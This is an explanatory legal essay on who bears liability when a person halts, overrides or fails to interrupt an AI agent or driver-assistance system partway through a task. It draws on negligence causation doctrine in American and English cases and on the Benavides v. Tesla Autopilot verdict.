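# Who is responsible when an AI system's action is interrupted midway

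## What the law asks when someone steps into a chain of events

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, accounts or machines, with limited human direction. Because the task takes several steps, a person, a safety mechanism or another agent can interrupt it by changing or ending its action partway through. When harm follows, the developer that built the agent and the deployer that put it to use can blame the interrupter, and vice versa. Courts decided similar disputes involving ships, railways and police officers long before AI agents existed. They mostly applied the law of negligence, under which a person who fails to take reasonable care pays for the resulting harm, and usually asked whether the later act relieved the person who acted first of responsibility.

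In an invented example, a firm that services boilers uses an AI agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent is to (1) export the records to a temporary file, (2) set up the new database, (3) copy in the names and addresses, (4) delete the originals to free up space, (5) load the service histories from the temporary file and (6) check the result. After step four, an employee sees that the old database is empty, panics and presses stop. This ends the agent's session, which deletes the temporary file. The new database now has the names and addresses but not the service histories, and the original records have been deleted.

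Her stop would have caused the firm no loss if she had waited ten minutes or if the developer had put the deletion last.

The employee's act was a halt, because she stopped the system without giving it another command. If she had instead told the agent to rebuild everything from last month's backup, and the backup had overwritten the newest addresses, her act would have been an override. If the agent had stopped by itself after step four and passed the last two steps to her, the problem would lie in the handover, and a court would want to know what information the agent's message contained and how long she had to respond. Finally, the agent might have announced the deletion in advance, and she might have read the announcement and let the deletion run. This failure to interrupt differs legally from the other cases because she has done nothing, and people are not generally liable for doing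 nothing.

### Factual cause and legal cause

A claimant has to prove two kinds of causation, the first of which is factual. A factual cause is something without which the harm would not have happened, though courts have special rules for cases in which several causes were each enough. Lawyers call this the "but for" test, and the conduct of nearly everyone involved meets it. The boiler firm would still have its records if the developer had put the steps in a different order, if the firm had not used the agent, if the employee had not pressed the button, or if nobody had hired her. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted a standard textbook on this difficulty in *Exxon Co., U.S.A. v. Sofec, Inc.* (1996): "the causes of an event go back to the dawn of human events".

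So courts also require a legal cause, meaning a factual cause close enough to the harm for the law to impose liability. American judges usually call this "proximate cause". The Supreme Court borrowed an illustration from an older shipping case. Someone carelessly destroys a bridge, which delays a doctor, and the doctor's patient dies. Few judges would make the person who destroyed the bridge pay for the death.

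An intervening cause is an act or event that comes after the defendant's conduct and helps produce the harm. A superseding cause is an intervening cause that relieves the earlier actor of liability. The employee's halt is plainly an intervening cause, but whether it is a superseding one is disputed. The label can't settle the dispute, because courts apply it once they have used other tests to decide that the earlier actor should not be liable.

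### The American tests

American negligence law comes mostly from state courts, so no single code sets it out. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors, publishes the closest substitute, a series of Restatements that courts are free to adopt or ignore. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, from 1965, conduct is a legal cause of harm only if it was a "substantial factor" in producing it. Pennsylvania's highest court adopted this test, which *Vattimo v. Lower Bucks Hospital* sets out. Several other sections of the Restatement cover people who act after the original conduct.

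Section 442 lists six considerations. Three concern the later force: whether it caused a different kind of harm from the one the first actor's negligence threatened, whether it looks extraordinary in hindsight given the circumstances in which it operated, and whether it arose independently of the situation the first actor created or was a normal result of it. The other three concern a third person's role: whether that person acted or merely failed to act, whether the act was a wrong against the victim, and how blameworthy it was.

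The developer in the boiler example does badly on this list. It ordered the steps so that, for a time, any interruption would destroy data, and the firm suffered exactly that harm. It is normal for an employee to stop a program when a database suddenly empties, and the agent had created the situation she was responding to. The developer can fairly say that she acted, and perhaps that she acted carelessly, but it will struggle to say much more.

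Her carelessness would not be enough in any case to make her act a superseding cause. Under section 447, a third person's negligent act does not supersede if any of these is true: the first actor should have realised that someone might act that way; a reasonable person who knew the situation would not regard the act as highly extraordinary; or the act was a normal consequence of the situation and was not done in an extraordinarily negligent manner. This standard easily allows for ordinary panic and clumsiness in the person who interrupts, which makes it hard on whoever made the interruption necessary.

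Section 449 covers the case where the later act is the very danger that the first actor should have guarded against. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials for law students, says that under sections 448 and 449 together, a later negligent or criminal act does not cut off liability if it was a foreseeable result of the defendant's negligence, or if its likelihood was the reason the defendant's conduct was negligent. A student note in the *Texas Law Review*, *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, quotes Judge Richard Posner's example of a zoo that lets a tiger escape and cannot avoid liability by blaming the tiger for the mauling. Courts outside America reason the same way. In CLIC's *Legal causation*, a guide to Hong Kong law for the general public, a decorator who leaves a house unlocked is liable when a thief walks in, because the point of locking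 the door was to keep thieves out.

This nearly settles the question for a developer who builds in a stop button. The developer has accepted that people will press it, often at bad moments and without knowing what the machine is doing. If the developer was negligent because a stop between steps four and five would destroy the data, it cannot then claim that the stop was unforeseeable.

Under Section 452, a third person's failure to prevent the harm is generally not a superseding cause, so the developer cannot escape liability by showing that an alert employee would have caught the problem. The exception is when, "because of lapse of time or otherwise", the duty to prevent the harm has shifted from the first actor to the third person. The Institute acknowledges in its comment on the section that no comprehensive rule determines when this happens. It directs courts to consider the size of the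 danger, the third person's position and knowledge of the risk, the likelihood that they would take care, their relation to the other parties, and the time that has passed.

*Braun v. New Hope Township*, described in the *Texas Law Review* note, illustrates how a duty can move from one party to another. A farmer broke a "road closed" sign with his tractor. The township learned of it and put the sign back, but shorter than before and at the right-hand side of the road instead of the middle. An accident happened a month later, and the court held that the farmer was not liable because the township's negligent repair was a superseding cause. The township knew of the hazard, had authority over the road, had taken on the repair and had a month to notice its mistake. An employee who receives control of a half-finished migration with a one-line message and thirty seconds to act has very little of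 what the township had. If the message explains what remains and she has the afternoon to deal with it, the argument that the duty has moved to her is much stronger.

The Restatement (Third), whose volume on physical harm appeared in 2010, replaces most of this with one test. Under section 34, where an independent act is also a factual cause, the first actor is liable only for harms that result from "the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". Lawyers call this the scope of risk. A court first identifies which kinds of harm made the defendant's conduct negligent, then checks whether the harm that occurred is among them. Deleting the only complete records before copying them is negligent because the records might be lost. Since the firm did lose its records, it matters much less whether a power cut or a nervous employee caused the loss.

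Much depends on how broadly a court describes the risk. The *Texas Law Review* note contrasts an older approach, in which the particular harm must have been enough by itself to make the conduct negligent, with a newer one, which covers far more harms because the harm need only be among those that the conduct risked. In *Derdiarian v. Felix*, a driver who had skipped his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed into a construction site, where his car threw a worker into a container of boiling-hot liquid. The contractor had not properly secured the site. The court let a jury decide whether the contractor should have foreseen an accident of that general kind, and did not require that it foresee the seizure itself.

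On this evidence, the note concludes that superseding cause has begun to disappear from American law and will not fully shield AI developers. The trend is real, but "disappear" overstates it. In *Exxon*, the defendants counted at least 44 of the 46 comparative-fault states as still recognising the doctrine, and their opponent could name no decision to the contrary. That count dates from 1996, so it doesn't show whether the doctrine has declined since. The note also observes that judges keep using the old terms after their reasoning has changed, and that some courts still give extra weight to intervening crimes. If a developer pleads superseding cause today, the court will probably recognise the doctrine by name but decide the question on foreseeability.

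The note also considers the opposing argument that systems which keep learning after sale behave so unpredictably that their own conduct should count as the superseding cause and free their makers from liability. According to the note, this argument will probably fail for the reason given in *Derdiarian*, which is that courts do not require anyone to foresee the exact manner of the harm. *Legal Causation and AI* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on private law, points out that if an AI system can be an intervening agent, using one becomes a way to avoid liability.

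### The English test

In English law, a later act that breaks the chain of causation is called a new intervening act, or *novus actus interveniens*. The Court of Appeal summarised the case law in *Clay v TUI UK Ltd* (2018). Lord Justice Hamblen wrote that a court must judge whether the later act was the sole effective cause of the harm, so that it had "eclipsed" the earlier wrong. He gave three considerations for human conduct. The more foreseeable the later act was, the less likely it is to break the chain. An unreasonable act is more likely to break it, and several cases require a high degree of unreasonableness. The chain is also more likely to break the more deliberate, informed and free the person's choice was.

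The facts of *Clay* are a good test of all three. A hotel balcony door in Tenerife locked behind Philip Clay, his wife and his parents, trapping them outside at night. After they had tried for about thirty minutes to attract attention, Clay climbed over the rail to step across to the next balcony, a gap of 78 centimetres between the ledges. The ledge was only decorative and gave way, and he fell about twenty feet and fractured his skull. The trial judge found that nobody on the balcony had been in danger, since the night was warm and there was no fire, and that Clay had no reason to think the ledge would hold him. The appeal judges upheld, by two to one, his finding that the climb broke the chain between the faulty lock and the injury. Lord Justice Moylan dissented because he did not think the climb was unreasonable enough to break it.

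The majority relied on a distinction from an 1869 railway case. Someone the defendant has put in danger may take risks to escape, and the defendant is liable for the result, but someone who runs into danger to avoid mere inconvenience generally bears the result himself. In *Sayers v Harlow* (1958), a woman locked in a public lavatory by a defective lock slipped on a toilet roll while trying to climb out. She had taken a small risk to escape a considerable nuisance, and she won her case, with her damages reduced by a quarter. Clay took a greater risk relative to the inconvenience he faced.

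Comparing the danger avoided with the risk taken suits interruptions very well. The boiler firm's employee believed she was watching the company's records being destroyed, and she used the only control she had. She was mistaken, but she did not know about the temporary file, so her choice was deliberate but hardly informed. If the screen had warned her that stopping now would erase the only complete copy, and she had pressed the button anyway, Hamblen's third consideration would count against her, and the second might too.

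The later actor's knowledge was central to *Borealis AB v Geogas Trading SA* (2010), an English contract case that is the closest equivalent of a failure to interrupt that doesn't involve AI. Geogas sold Borealis butane for its chemical plant in Sweden. The butane contained fluorides, which turned into hydrofluoric acid inside the plant. Two hours after unloading began, an alarm showed that the water in one part of the system had become too acidic, but the operators carried on. More than a day later, gas alarms went off because the acid had eaten through the heat exchanger tubes. Geogas admitted supplying contaminated butane but argued that Borealis had broken the chain of causation by ignoring the first alarm.

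Lord Justice Gross held that recklessness will ordinarily break the chain of causation, but that mere unreasonableness will not always do so. Between the two, a break becomes more likely the more the claimant knows about the breach and the danger. Borealis did not know that the butane contained fluorides. The acidity alarm was meant to detect weak acids that arise in normal running, and Borealis's production manager testified that the alarm was unreliable and that nobody treated it as urgent. Keating Chambers, in *Borealis AG v Geogas AS* (2010), reports that the chain was not broken and Geogas remained liable.

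Gross contrasted an unreported case from 1992, *Schering Agrochemicals v Resibel*, in which a factory's owners learned from a small fire that their new safety device did not work but kept the production line going. Three weeks later there was a serious fire, and the device's suppliers were not liable for it. The two rulings together suggest that an alert shifts responsibility to the operator only to the extent that the operator can learn from it what is wrong. A dashboard that flashes amber forty times a day would therefore do little to reduce the responsibility of the developer who installed it.

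English judges are also reluctant to make a first wrongdoer pay for what strangers do on purpose. In *Lamb v Camden LBC* (1981), a council's contractors broke a water main, the water undermined a house, and squatters moved into the empty building and wrecked it. The Court of Appeal considered Lord Reid's suggestion, from an earlier case, that a first wrongdoer stays liable for a stranger's act only if that act was very likely to happen. The council did not have to pay for the squatters' damage.

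The effect of a break in the chain depends on who the later actor is. In *Clay* and *Borealis* it was the claimant, so a break would have left the claimant with nothing. When the later actor is a third person, the victim can usually sue that person instead, so a judge who finds the first wrongdoer not liable is choosing which of two defendants pays.

### Three people in someone else's emergency

In December 1939 two British steamships, the *Oropesa* and the *Manchester Regiment*, were crossing the North Atlantic on opposite courses without lights, as wartime practice required. The *Oropesa* had left her convoy to pick up survivors from another sinking. They collided almost head-on. According to a newspaper report in the Old Mersey Times' *Oropesa and Manchester Regiment Admiralty Court Judgement 1940* (1940), the trial judge found that the *Manchester Regiment* had turned the wrong way at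 full speed without sounding her whistle, and that she was four-fifths to blame and the *Oropesa* one-fifth.

After the collision with the *Oropesa* badly damaged his ship, the master of the *Manchester Regiment* set out in a lifeboat with some of his crew to board the *Oropesa* and discuss what to do. An unexpected cross sea capsized the boat and nine men drowned, including the ship's sixth engineer. His family sued the *Oropesa*'s owners, who argued that the master's decision to put to sea in a small boat in bad weather, not the collision, had caused the engineer's death.

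In *Edwin Lord and Another v. Pacific Steam Navigation Company* (1942), known to lawyers as *The Oropesa*, the Court of Appeal found for the family. The master's decision was voluntary, but it was reasonable, and he made it because of the collision, while trying to save his ship. Lord Wright held that a later act breaks the chain only if it is unwarrantable, unreasonable or extraneous. The *Oropesa*'s minor share of the blame for the collision did not affect whether the chain was broken.

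*Knightley v Johns* (1981) also began with a crash and ended with a second injury, but the court reached the opposite result. In October 1974, a driver named Johns negligently overturned his car near the exit of a one-way road tunnel in Birmingham, beyond a blind bend. The police inspector who took charge forgot to close the tunnel to traffic. When he remembered, he told two motorcycle constables to go back and close it. They rode against the traffic for about three-tenths of a mile, with headlights, flashing lights and horns on, and near the entrance an oncoming car hit Constable Knightley. According to evidence recounted in the Court of Appeal's judgment, he could have taken the surface roads instead, in about three and a half minutes.

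The trial judge had put the whole blame on Johns, but the appeal judges cleared him and held the inspector liable. They faulted the inspector's order, which broke police standing instructions. Lord Justice Stephenson thought the constable had acted reasonably in obeying it. He accepted that rescuers make mistakes and that a careless driver must expect some, but found that too much had gone wrong here, in too many different ways, for Johns to be liable for the result. He added that negligent conduct is more likely than careful conduct to break the chain of causation, and a positive act more likely than inaction. This is awkward guidance for someone deciding whether to override a machine, because the more they do to interrupt it, the more of the responsibility may fall on them.

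*Knightley* is the least secure of the three rulings as a guide to interrupted AI agents. Under section 447 of the Restatement (Second), a flustered inspector's bad order at a crash scene may not seem "highly extraordinary", so an American court could easily have kept Johns in the case and divided the damages between him and the police.

*Exxon v. Sofec* is the clearest of the three cases because it has a timetable. The tanker *Exxon Houston* was delivering oil through floating hoses at a mooring in Hawaii when a heavy storm broke the chain that held her. The last hose parted at 17:28, and a length of it trailed from the ship and threatened to foul the propeller. By 18:03 a small assisting vessel had the hose under control. By 18:30 the captain had taken the ship out to sea, and the trial court found that she had reached safety. From then until 20:04 nobody plotted her position, though the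 captain had the time and crew to do it. At 19:56 he turned towards the shore. At 20:04 he had someone plot the ship's position and saw that he was heading for a reef. The ship ran aground moments later and was a total loss.

Exxon sued the companies that owned and operated the mooring and the firm that had manufactured it, and the operators brought in the makers and suppliers of the chain. The trial court split the case and heard the captain's conduct first. It found his failure to plot the ship's position extraordinarily negligent, unforeseeable and "entirely independent" of the breakout, because he had made his decisions calmly, under no pressure from imminent danger. Exxon was responsible for its captain's conduct, so it bore the entire loss, and the court never had to decide who was at fault for the broken chain. The Supreme Court affirmed unanimously. Exxon's warranty claims failed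 along with its negligence claims, because contract law has its own requirement of legal cause.

The master of the *Manchester Regiment* and the captain of the *Houston* both made fatal choices after someone else had helped put their ships in trouble. The master chose while his ship was still in danger and he had no safe way to wait, whereas the captain had an hour and a half in open water. The Birmingham inspector's case falls between these two. The hazard in the tunnel was real and growing, so he had reason to hurry, but a better order was available and would have taken a few minutes. Time pressure excuses a poor choice among bad options, but it did not excuse him for overlooking a good one. Once the first danger has passed, the later actor no longer has that excuse and is responsible for their own mistakes.

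In an interrupted software task, the equivalent of the *Houston*'s open water is a safe state, in which the stopped system does no further harm. Suppose the boiler firm's agent had stopped with every record intact in the temporary file and a notice saying so, and an employee had deleted the file the next morning without reading the notice. The developer could then cite *Exxon* with some confidence. In our example, however, the halt itself destroyed the file. The agent never reached a safe state, and the employee was still dealing with the emergency when she acted.

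### Dividing the loss

If a court finds that the chain has broken, the first actor escapes liability entirely; otherwise, the first actor can be liable for the whole loss. Most legal systems now have a less drastic option, comparative fault, which divides damages by percentages of responsibility. Before it spread, a claimant who was even slightly at fault commonly recovered nothing, and American admiralty courts split property losses equally regardless of the degrees of blame until the Supreme Court ended the practice in 1975.

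How much a victim can collect from each defendant depends on the liability rule as well as the defendant's percentage of fault. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole recoverable loss from any one defendant, which may then seek contribution, meaning repayment of the others' shares. If one defendant cannot pay, the victim bears that share of the loss under several liability, while the other defendants can be made to cover it under joint and several liability.

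Suppose that one of the boiler firm's customers is a landlord, who must now pay $100,000 to have all his boilers inspected again because the service histories are gone. A jury finds the developer 60 per cent responsible for its ordering of the steps, and the firm, which answers for its employee, 30 per cent. It puts the last 10 per cent on the landlord, who had agreed to keep his own copies of the certificates and had not. (Negligence law often refuses claims for purely financial loss, so a real landlord might have to rely on contract. Gross applied the same test for a broken chain there.)

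| Rule | What the landlord collects if everyone can pay | What he collects if the developer is bankrupt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any fault by the victim bars the claim | $0 | $0 |
| Comparative fault, several liability | $90,000: $60,000 from the developer and $30,000 from the firm | $30,000 |
| Comparative fault, joint and several liability | $90,000, all of it from either one if he likes | $90,000, from the firm |
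| The halt is a superseding cause | $75,000, from the firm | $75,000, from the firm |

With joint and several liability, a firm that pays the full $90,000 can claim $60,000 back from the developer, but it bears the loss if the developer can't pay. In the last row, the developer is not liable, so the firm's 30 points of fault and the landlord's 10 become 75 and 25 per cent. The landlord is $15,000 worse off than he would be with two solvent defendants. The firm's share rises from $30,000 to $75,000 and the developer's falls from $60,000 to nothing, which explains why developers favour the argument. Many American states have restricted joint and several liability, and statutes on particular products and vehicles change the rules further.

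Exxon's lawyers argued that dividing damages by percentage of fault had made the confusing doctrine of superseding cause unnecessary, since everyone whose fault was a factual cause could take a share. The Supreme Court answered that without the doctrine, courts would either have to consider remoteness anyway when setting the percentages or make defendants pay something for harms absurdly far removed from what they did. It also held that a court could consistently decide first who was a legal cause and then divide the damages among those who were. The *Texas Law Review* note predicts, however, that in practice an intervening act in AI cases will reduce a developer's share more often than it eliminates it.

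English judges have long been able to find the chain of causation unbroken and still reduce the claimant's damages. The claimant in *Sayers* lost a quarter. *When does a risky act break the chain of causation*, by Thompsons, a firm that acts for injured workers, describes a man whose employer had negligently injured him and who, about four years later, tripped over an obstruction while not using his sticks. The parties agreed on a one-third deduction if the employer was liable for the second injury, and the court approved it. Two successive wrongdoers can also share a loss. Mills & Reeve, another English law firm, reports *Rahman v Arearose*, in which an employer was liable for an assault that injured a worker's eye, and a surgeon's negligence then blinded the eye. Lord Justice Laws rejected the idea that later negligence always extinguishes an earlier wrong. The worker's psychiatric illness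 came from both events, and each defendant had to compensate him for the damage it had caused.

If the *Houston*'s owners had been able to get a deduction of this kind, they might have recovered something for the broken mooring. Whether a court reduces the damages by a percentage or finds that the chain of causation was broken often depends on how bad the second mistake looks to the judge. The court in *Clay* split two to one on agreed facts, which shows how unpredictable that can be.

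### The interrupter who does nothing

A claimant who seeks damages for negligence from a person who failed to interrupt, rather than from one who halted or overrode something, must first show that the person owed a duty of care. In both America and England, people ordinarily have no duty to rescue a stranger. Section 314 of the Restatement (Second) applies this rule even to a person who realises that help is needed. Without the rule, liability for a single accident could reach everyone who saw it coming, with no principle for deciding which of them had to act.

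The exceptions depend on some prior connection. A person who created the danger must take care to prevent the harm. So must someone who has undertaken to protect the victim, or who has a recognised relationship with the victim or with the source of the danger, as an employer or a jailer does. An employee whose job is to watch the boiler firm's agent has taken on a responsibility, and if she ignores the announcement before step four, the firm will be liable for her failure. A colleague from accounts who happens to see the same message has no such responsibility. Another company's AI agent that detects the problem and carries on with its own work owes no duty, because the law does not treat software as a person. The claimant would have to show that the company behind it owed one.

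Section 452 covers a separate question, whether someone's inaction frees the first actor from liability. Inaction normally does not, so a developer can be fully liable for a disaster that three people watched and had no duty to prevent.

If the colleague from accounts intervenes by pressing stop, she must act with reasonable care. A court would judge her by what she could see and how long she had, as it judged the master of the *Manchester Regiment*. Even so, she has exposed herself to a claim that she would have avoided by doing nothing.

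## Benavides v. Tesla: a driver overrides the car

*Benavides v. Tesla* produced the first federal jury verdict on a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The driver had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator, but the car kept steering until less than two seconds before the crash. Tesla argued that the driver alone caused the crash. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla one-third responsible, and the company has appealed.

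In 2019, Tesla's Autopilot combined Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which held a set speed and kept a safe distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. The Society of Automotive Engineers classes such a system as Level 2, which means the driver must watch the road and be ready to brake and steer at any moment. The car also had forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

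### The last minute on Card Sound Road

George McGee drove the 100 miles between Boca Raton and the Key Largo area two or three times a week, and used Autopilot for at least 84 per cent of his driving time. Beth Bloom, the federal judge in southern Florida who heard the case, set out the agreed and disputed facts of his crash in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

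On the night of 25 April 2019, McGee was a few miles from home on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road with no central divider and almost no lighting. According to the owner's manual, drivers should use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let him switch it on here. Off the highway, the cruise control was capped at 45 miles per hour. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62.

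Pressing the accelerator did not switch Autopilot off. Both sides agreed that Autopilot stays engaged with the pedal a fifth of the way down, and that McGee never pressed harder than that. Autosteer kept steering, and the cruise control would have resumed its set speed if he had lifted his foot. The parties disagreed about whether pressing the pedal had disabled the emergency brakes and Autopilot's control over speed and braking.

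When a driver overrode the cruise control for six seconds, the dashboard showed a message that the cruise control would not brake. McGee's car displayed this message 66 seconds before the crash, then gave him no other alert for more than a minute.

McGee was on the phone to American Airlines, trying to book a flight, when he dropped the phone and reached to the floor for it, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*. Meanwhile the car detected a stop sign, the stop line, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. It sounded no warning and did not brake, although its collision warning and emergency brakes could both work at up to 90 miles per hour. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot shut down with a visual alert and no stated reason, which was technically a handover but gave McGee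 no chance to respond.

The car ran through the T-junction and struck the side of the Tahoe, pushing it into Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, and Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. The crash killed Benavides and badly injured Angulo. "I wasn't looking," McGee told the emergency operator. He later accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about eleven seconds at 62 miles per hour.

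McGee had been inattentive on earlier drives too. When a driver's hands stayed off the wheel, the car gave escalating warnings, and after three of them it disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a strikeout. But shifting into Park and back into Drive counted as a new drive, so McGee would pull over, do that and resume using Autopilot, on average within two and a half minutes. He had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. On his last drive, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another.

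### Sole cause or invited carelessness

Tesla asked Bloom to rule before trial that McGee was the sole proximate cause. He had chosen his own speed, taken his eyes off the road and admitted both. The plaintiffs' experts, the engineer Alan Moore and the vehicle-safety researcher Mary Cummings, had conceded that drivers without Autopilot also drop their phones, that some also run that stop sign, and that blocking Autopilot on Card Sound Road would not have stopped McGee from accelerating. Moore also agreed that McGee was in a better position than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds.

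Tesla (2025) made the argument more bluntly in its motion to set aside the verdict. No other car, its lawyers wrote, "would have stopped when the driver was telling it to 'go.'" They also argued that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, and that manufacturers will stop adding such features if they have to pay for the harm those few drivers cause.

The plaintiffs replied that Tesla did not have to be the only cause, or even the main one, and that a manufacturer must guard against foreseeable carelessness. They argued that a driver's negligence would free Tesla entirely only if it was "highly unusual, extraordinary, or bizarre". McGee's negligence did not fit that description. In 2017, two years before the crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, had recommended that makers of Level 2 cars confine their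 driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways of detecting when drivers stop paying attention. Tesla's own records showed that McGee himself had repeatedly stopped paying attention.

The 45-mile-per-hour limit also helps the plaintiffs more than it helps Tesla. To apply it, the car had to detect what kind of road it was on. Tesla therefore had the information to keep Autopilot off Card Sound Road, but used it to set a lower speed, which the driver could cancel by pressing lightly on a pedal. General Motors was already restricting Super Cruise to suitable roads.

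The marketing evidence was weaker. A Tesla commercial had said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", and Elon Musk, the chief executive, had said in 2016 that the car's radar would brake for anything dense, even an alien spaceship. But nothing showed that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's remarks, and he did not think they had affected his decision to buy the car. His own account of what he expected helped the plaintiffs more. He knew the car was not self-driving and that he was responsible for it, but he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would keep him in his lane and avoid crashes.

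The crash tests also depended on how much McGee had overridden. Ryan Harrington, an expert for Tesla, tested 2019 models from Mercedes-Benz, Subaru and Volvo to show that no car of that year would have avoided the Tahoe. He left their driver-assistance systems switched off because, in Tesla's view, McGee had overridden his. Bloom excluded the daytime tests as too unlike the crash but admitted the night-time ones. She expected to tell the jurors that the systems had been off and let them decide whether McGee's had been fully engaged. Cummings could not say whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brakes or whether the brakes had failed independently.

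### How the judge treated causation

In June 2025 Bloom refused to end the case, and her order sets out Florida's tests for causation. A plaintiff must show that "but for the defect, the injury would not have occurred". The evidence must also make it "more likely than not that the conduct of the defendant was a substantial factor", but that conduct need not be "the exclusive or even the primary cause of an injury".

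Applying these tests, she found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that both McGee and Tesla had substantially contributed to the crash. McGee's admission that he was responsible for driving safely did not make him solely responsible. Autopilot's design had arguably led drivers to rely on it too much, and letting them use it on unsuitable roads increased the chance that they would rely on it where Tesla knew it was unlikely to work. She called these dangers foreseeable. Her reasoning is close to the scope-of-risk test, since driver inattention is the danger that made the design defective.

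She was deciding only whether a reasonable jury could find for the plaintiffs, and at that stage she had to draw every reasonable inference in their favour.

The hardest part of their case was linking the design to McGee's conduct, because nobody could prove that he would have behaved differently without Autopilot. Moore argued that each strikeout should have disabled Autosteer for a week. After the strikeout earlier on the fatal drive, McGee would then have been driving by hand and probably paying more attention. Tesla objected that under a different rule the earlier strikeouts would have happened at different times, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been available that night. Bloom called the objection persuasive but left it to the jury. She reasoned that McGee would either have behaved better to avoid a week's suspension or have kept misusing the system, which would have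 made a suspension that day much more likely. She also noted that Tesla had since adopted a one-week suspension.

That reasoning justifies a trial, though it is far from proof. McGee might have dropped his phone in any car, but a driver who is steering for himself on a dark road and reaches down to the floor will soon notice the car drifting, and Autosteer removed that warning. Tesla's most plausible connection to the crash is therefore the steering, which McGee had not taken over.

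Bloom also let the plaintiffs argue that Tesla had failed to warn McGee. Florida law usually rejects such a claim when the user has not read the warnings, and McGee had never opened the manual. But a jury could find that Tesla had made the manual too hard to access by providing it only electronically. The dashboard messages did not defeat the claim either, because they told the driver what to do without mentioning that he might kill someone. Bloom dismissed the claims that this particular car was badly made and that Tesla had misled the plaintiffs themselves, who had not relied on anything it told them.

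In a motion after the trial, Tesla again argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had offered no new arguments.

### From $129 million to $243 million

The jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, it set damages at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share is therefore about $19.5 million and $23.1 million, which matches the rounded amounts that Insurance Journal gives for each claim.

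| | Jury's total | Tesla's 33 per cent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death of Benavides Leon | $59,000,000 | $19,470,000 |
| Injuries to Angulo | $70,000,000 | $23,100,000 |
| All compensatory damages | $129,000,000 | $42,570,000 |
| Punitive damages | | $200,000,000 |
| Judgment against Tesla | | $242,570,000 |

McGee's 67 per cent share comes to $86.43 million, which Tesla does not have to cover. He had settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum, so if he paid less than his share, they bear the difference. Under joint and several liability, they could have pursued Tesla for his share too, probably with a deduction for the settlement.

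In many states the result would also have depended on who was suing. According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, a driver who was 67 per cent at fault would collect nothing in most states. In those states, McGee would have collected nothing from Tesla for his own injuries, given the same override and the same division of fault. This rule matters because most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers.

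Punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate the victim, make up 82 per cent of the judgment, and the jury's division of fault did not reduce them. Before trial, Bloom had held that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla acted "in reckless disregard of human life" to develop its product and increase its profits (Fortune, 2025). Tesla says that Florida law requires recklessness equivalent to manslaughter, and that in any case a state cap limits punitive damages to three times its share of the compensatory award. If the compensatory award is unchanged, the cap would reduce punitive damages to about $127.7 million.

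The appeal was still pending before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit in August 2026. Outside groups and three state attorneys general had filed briefs in July. In one, described in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment and stresses that the driver was mostly at fault. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), leading a coalition of business groups, asked the court to throw out the whole verdict. It objects to any duty on carmakers to adopt safety features that are not yet standard in the industry.

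If the appeals court throws out only the punitive damages, the finding that McGee's override did not relieve Tesla of liability will stand. A ruling that McGee was the sole cause of the crash would help makers of supervised systems much more. For now, other courts may follow or ignore the decision, because it is a trial court's application of Florida law.

### Flooring the accelerator in Texas

In 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Texas and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, who was inside. The driver, Michael Butler, had reportedly been using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a newer Level 2 system that works on a much wider range of roads than the Autopilot of 2019. Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal "Autopilot" Crash* (2026) quotes Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI and software, who wrote that the car was travelling at 73 miles per hour and that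 Butler had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator "all the way to 100%". Local police and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, opened investigations.

Both drivers had a foot on the accelerator when their cars left the road and hit something large and plainly visible, but the overrides were very different. McGee pressed the pedal no more than a fifth of the way, going 17 miles per hour faster than the cruise control allowed, and he hit the Tahoe because he was not looking. His speed left less time to react and made the impact worse, but he could have run the same stop sign at 45 without the override. In the Texas crash, pressing the accelerator may itself have sent the car into the house.

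Nkozi Knight, commenting on the Marquette post, argued that this changes the analysis of causation, because a driver who floors the accelerator is actively controlling the car and cannot shift the main blame to it. He would treat the car's failure to brake or cut power as secondary. His argument is a sound place to start, but it assumes that Butler meant to accelerate. Elluswamy's figure, even if it is right, measures only how hard Butler pressed the pedal. Drivers sometimes hit the wrong pedal, and someone who has been supervising a car for miles with nothing to do may be more likely to make that mistake when startled.

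### When an override would be superseding

McGee's override would have helped Tesla far more if it had been complete. If he had switched Autopilot off when he turned onto Card Sound Road, driven by hand for ten minutes and then dropped his phone, he would have been in full control, with time to recover from anything Autopilot had done, like the captain of the *Exxon Houston*. Tesla might then not have been a factual cause of the crash, let alone a legal one.

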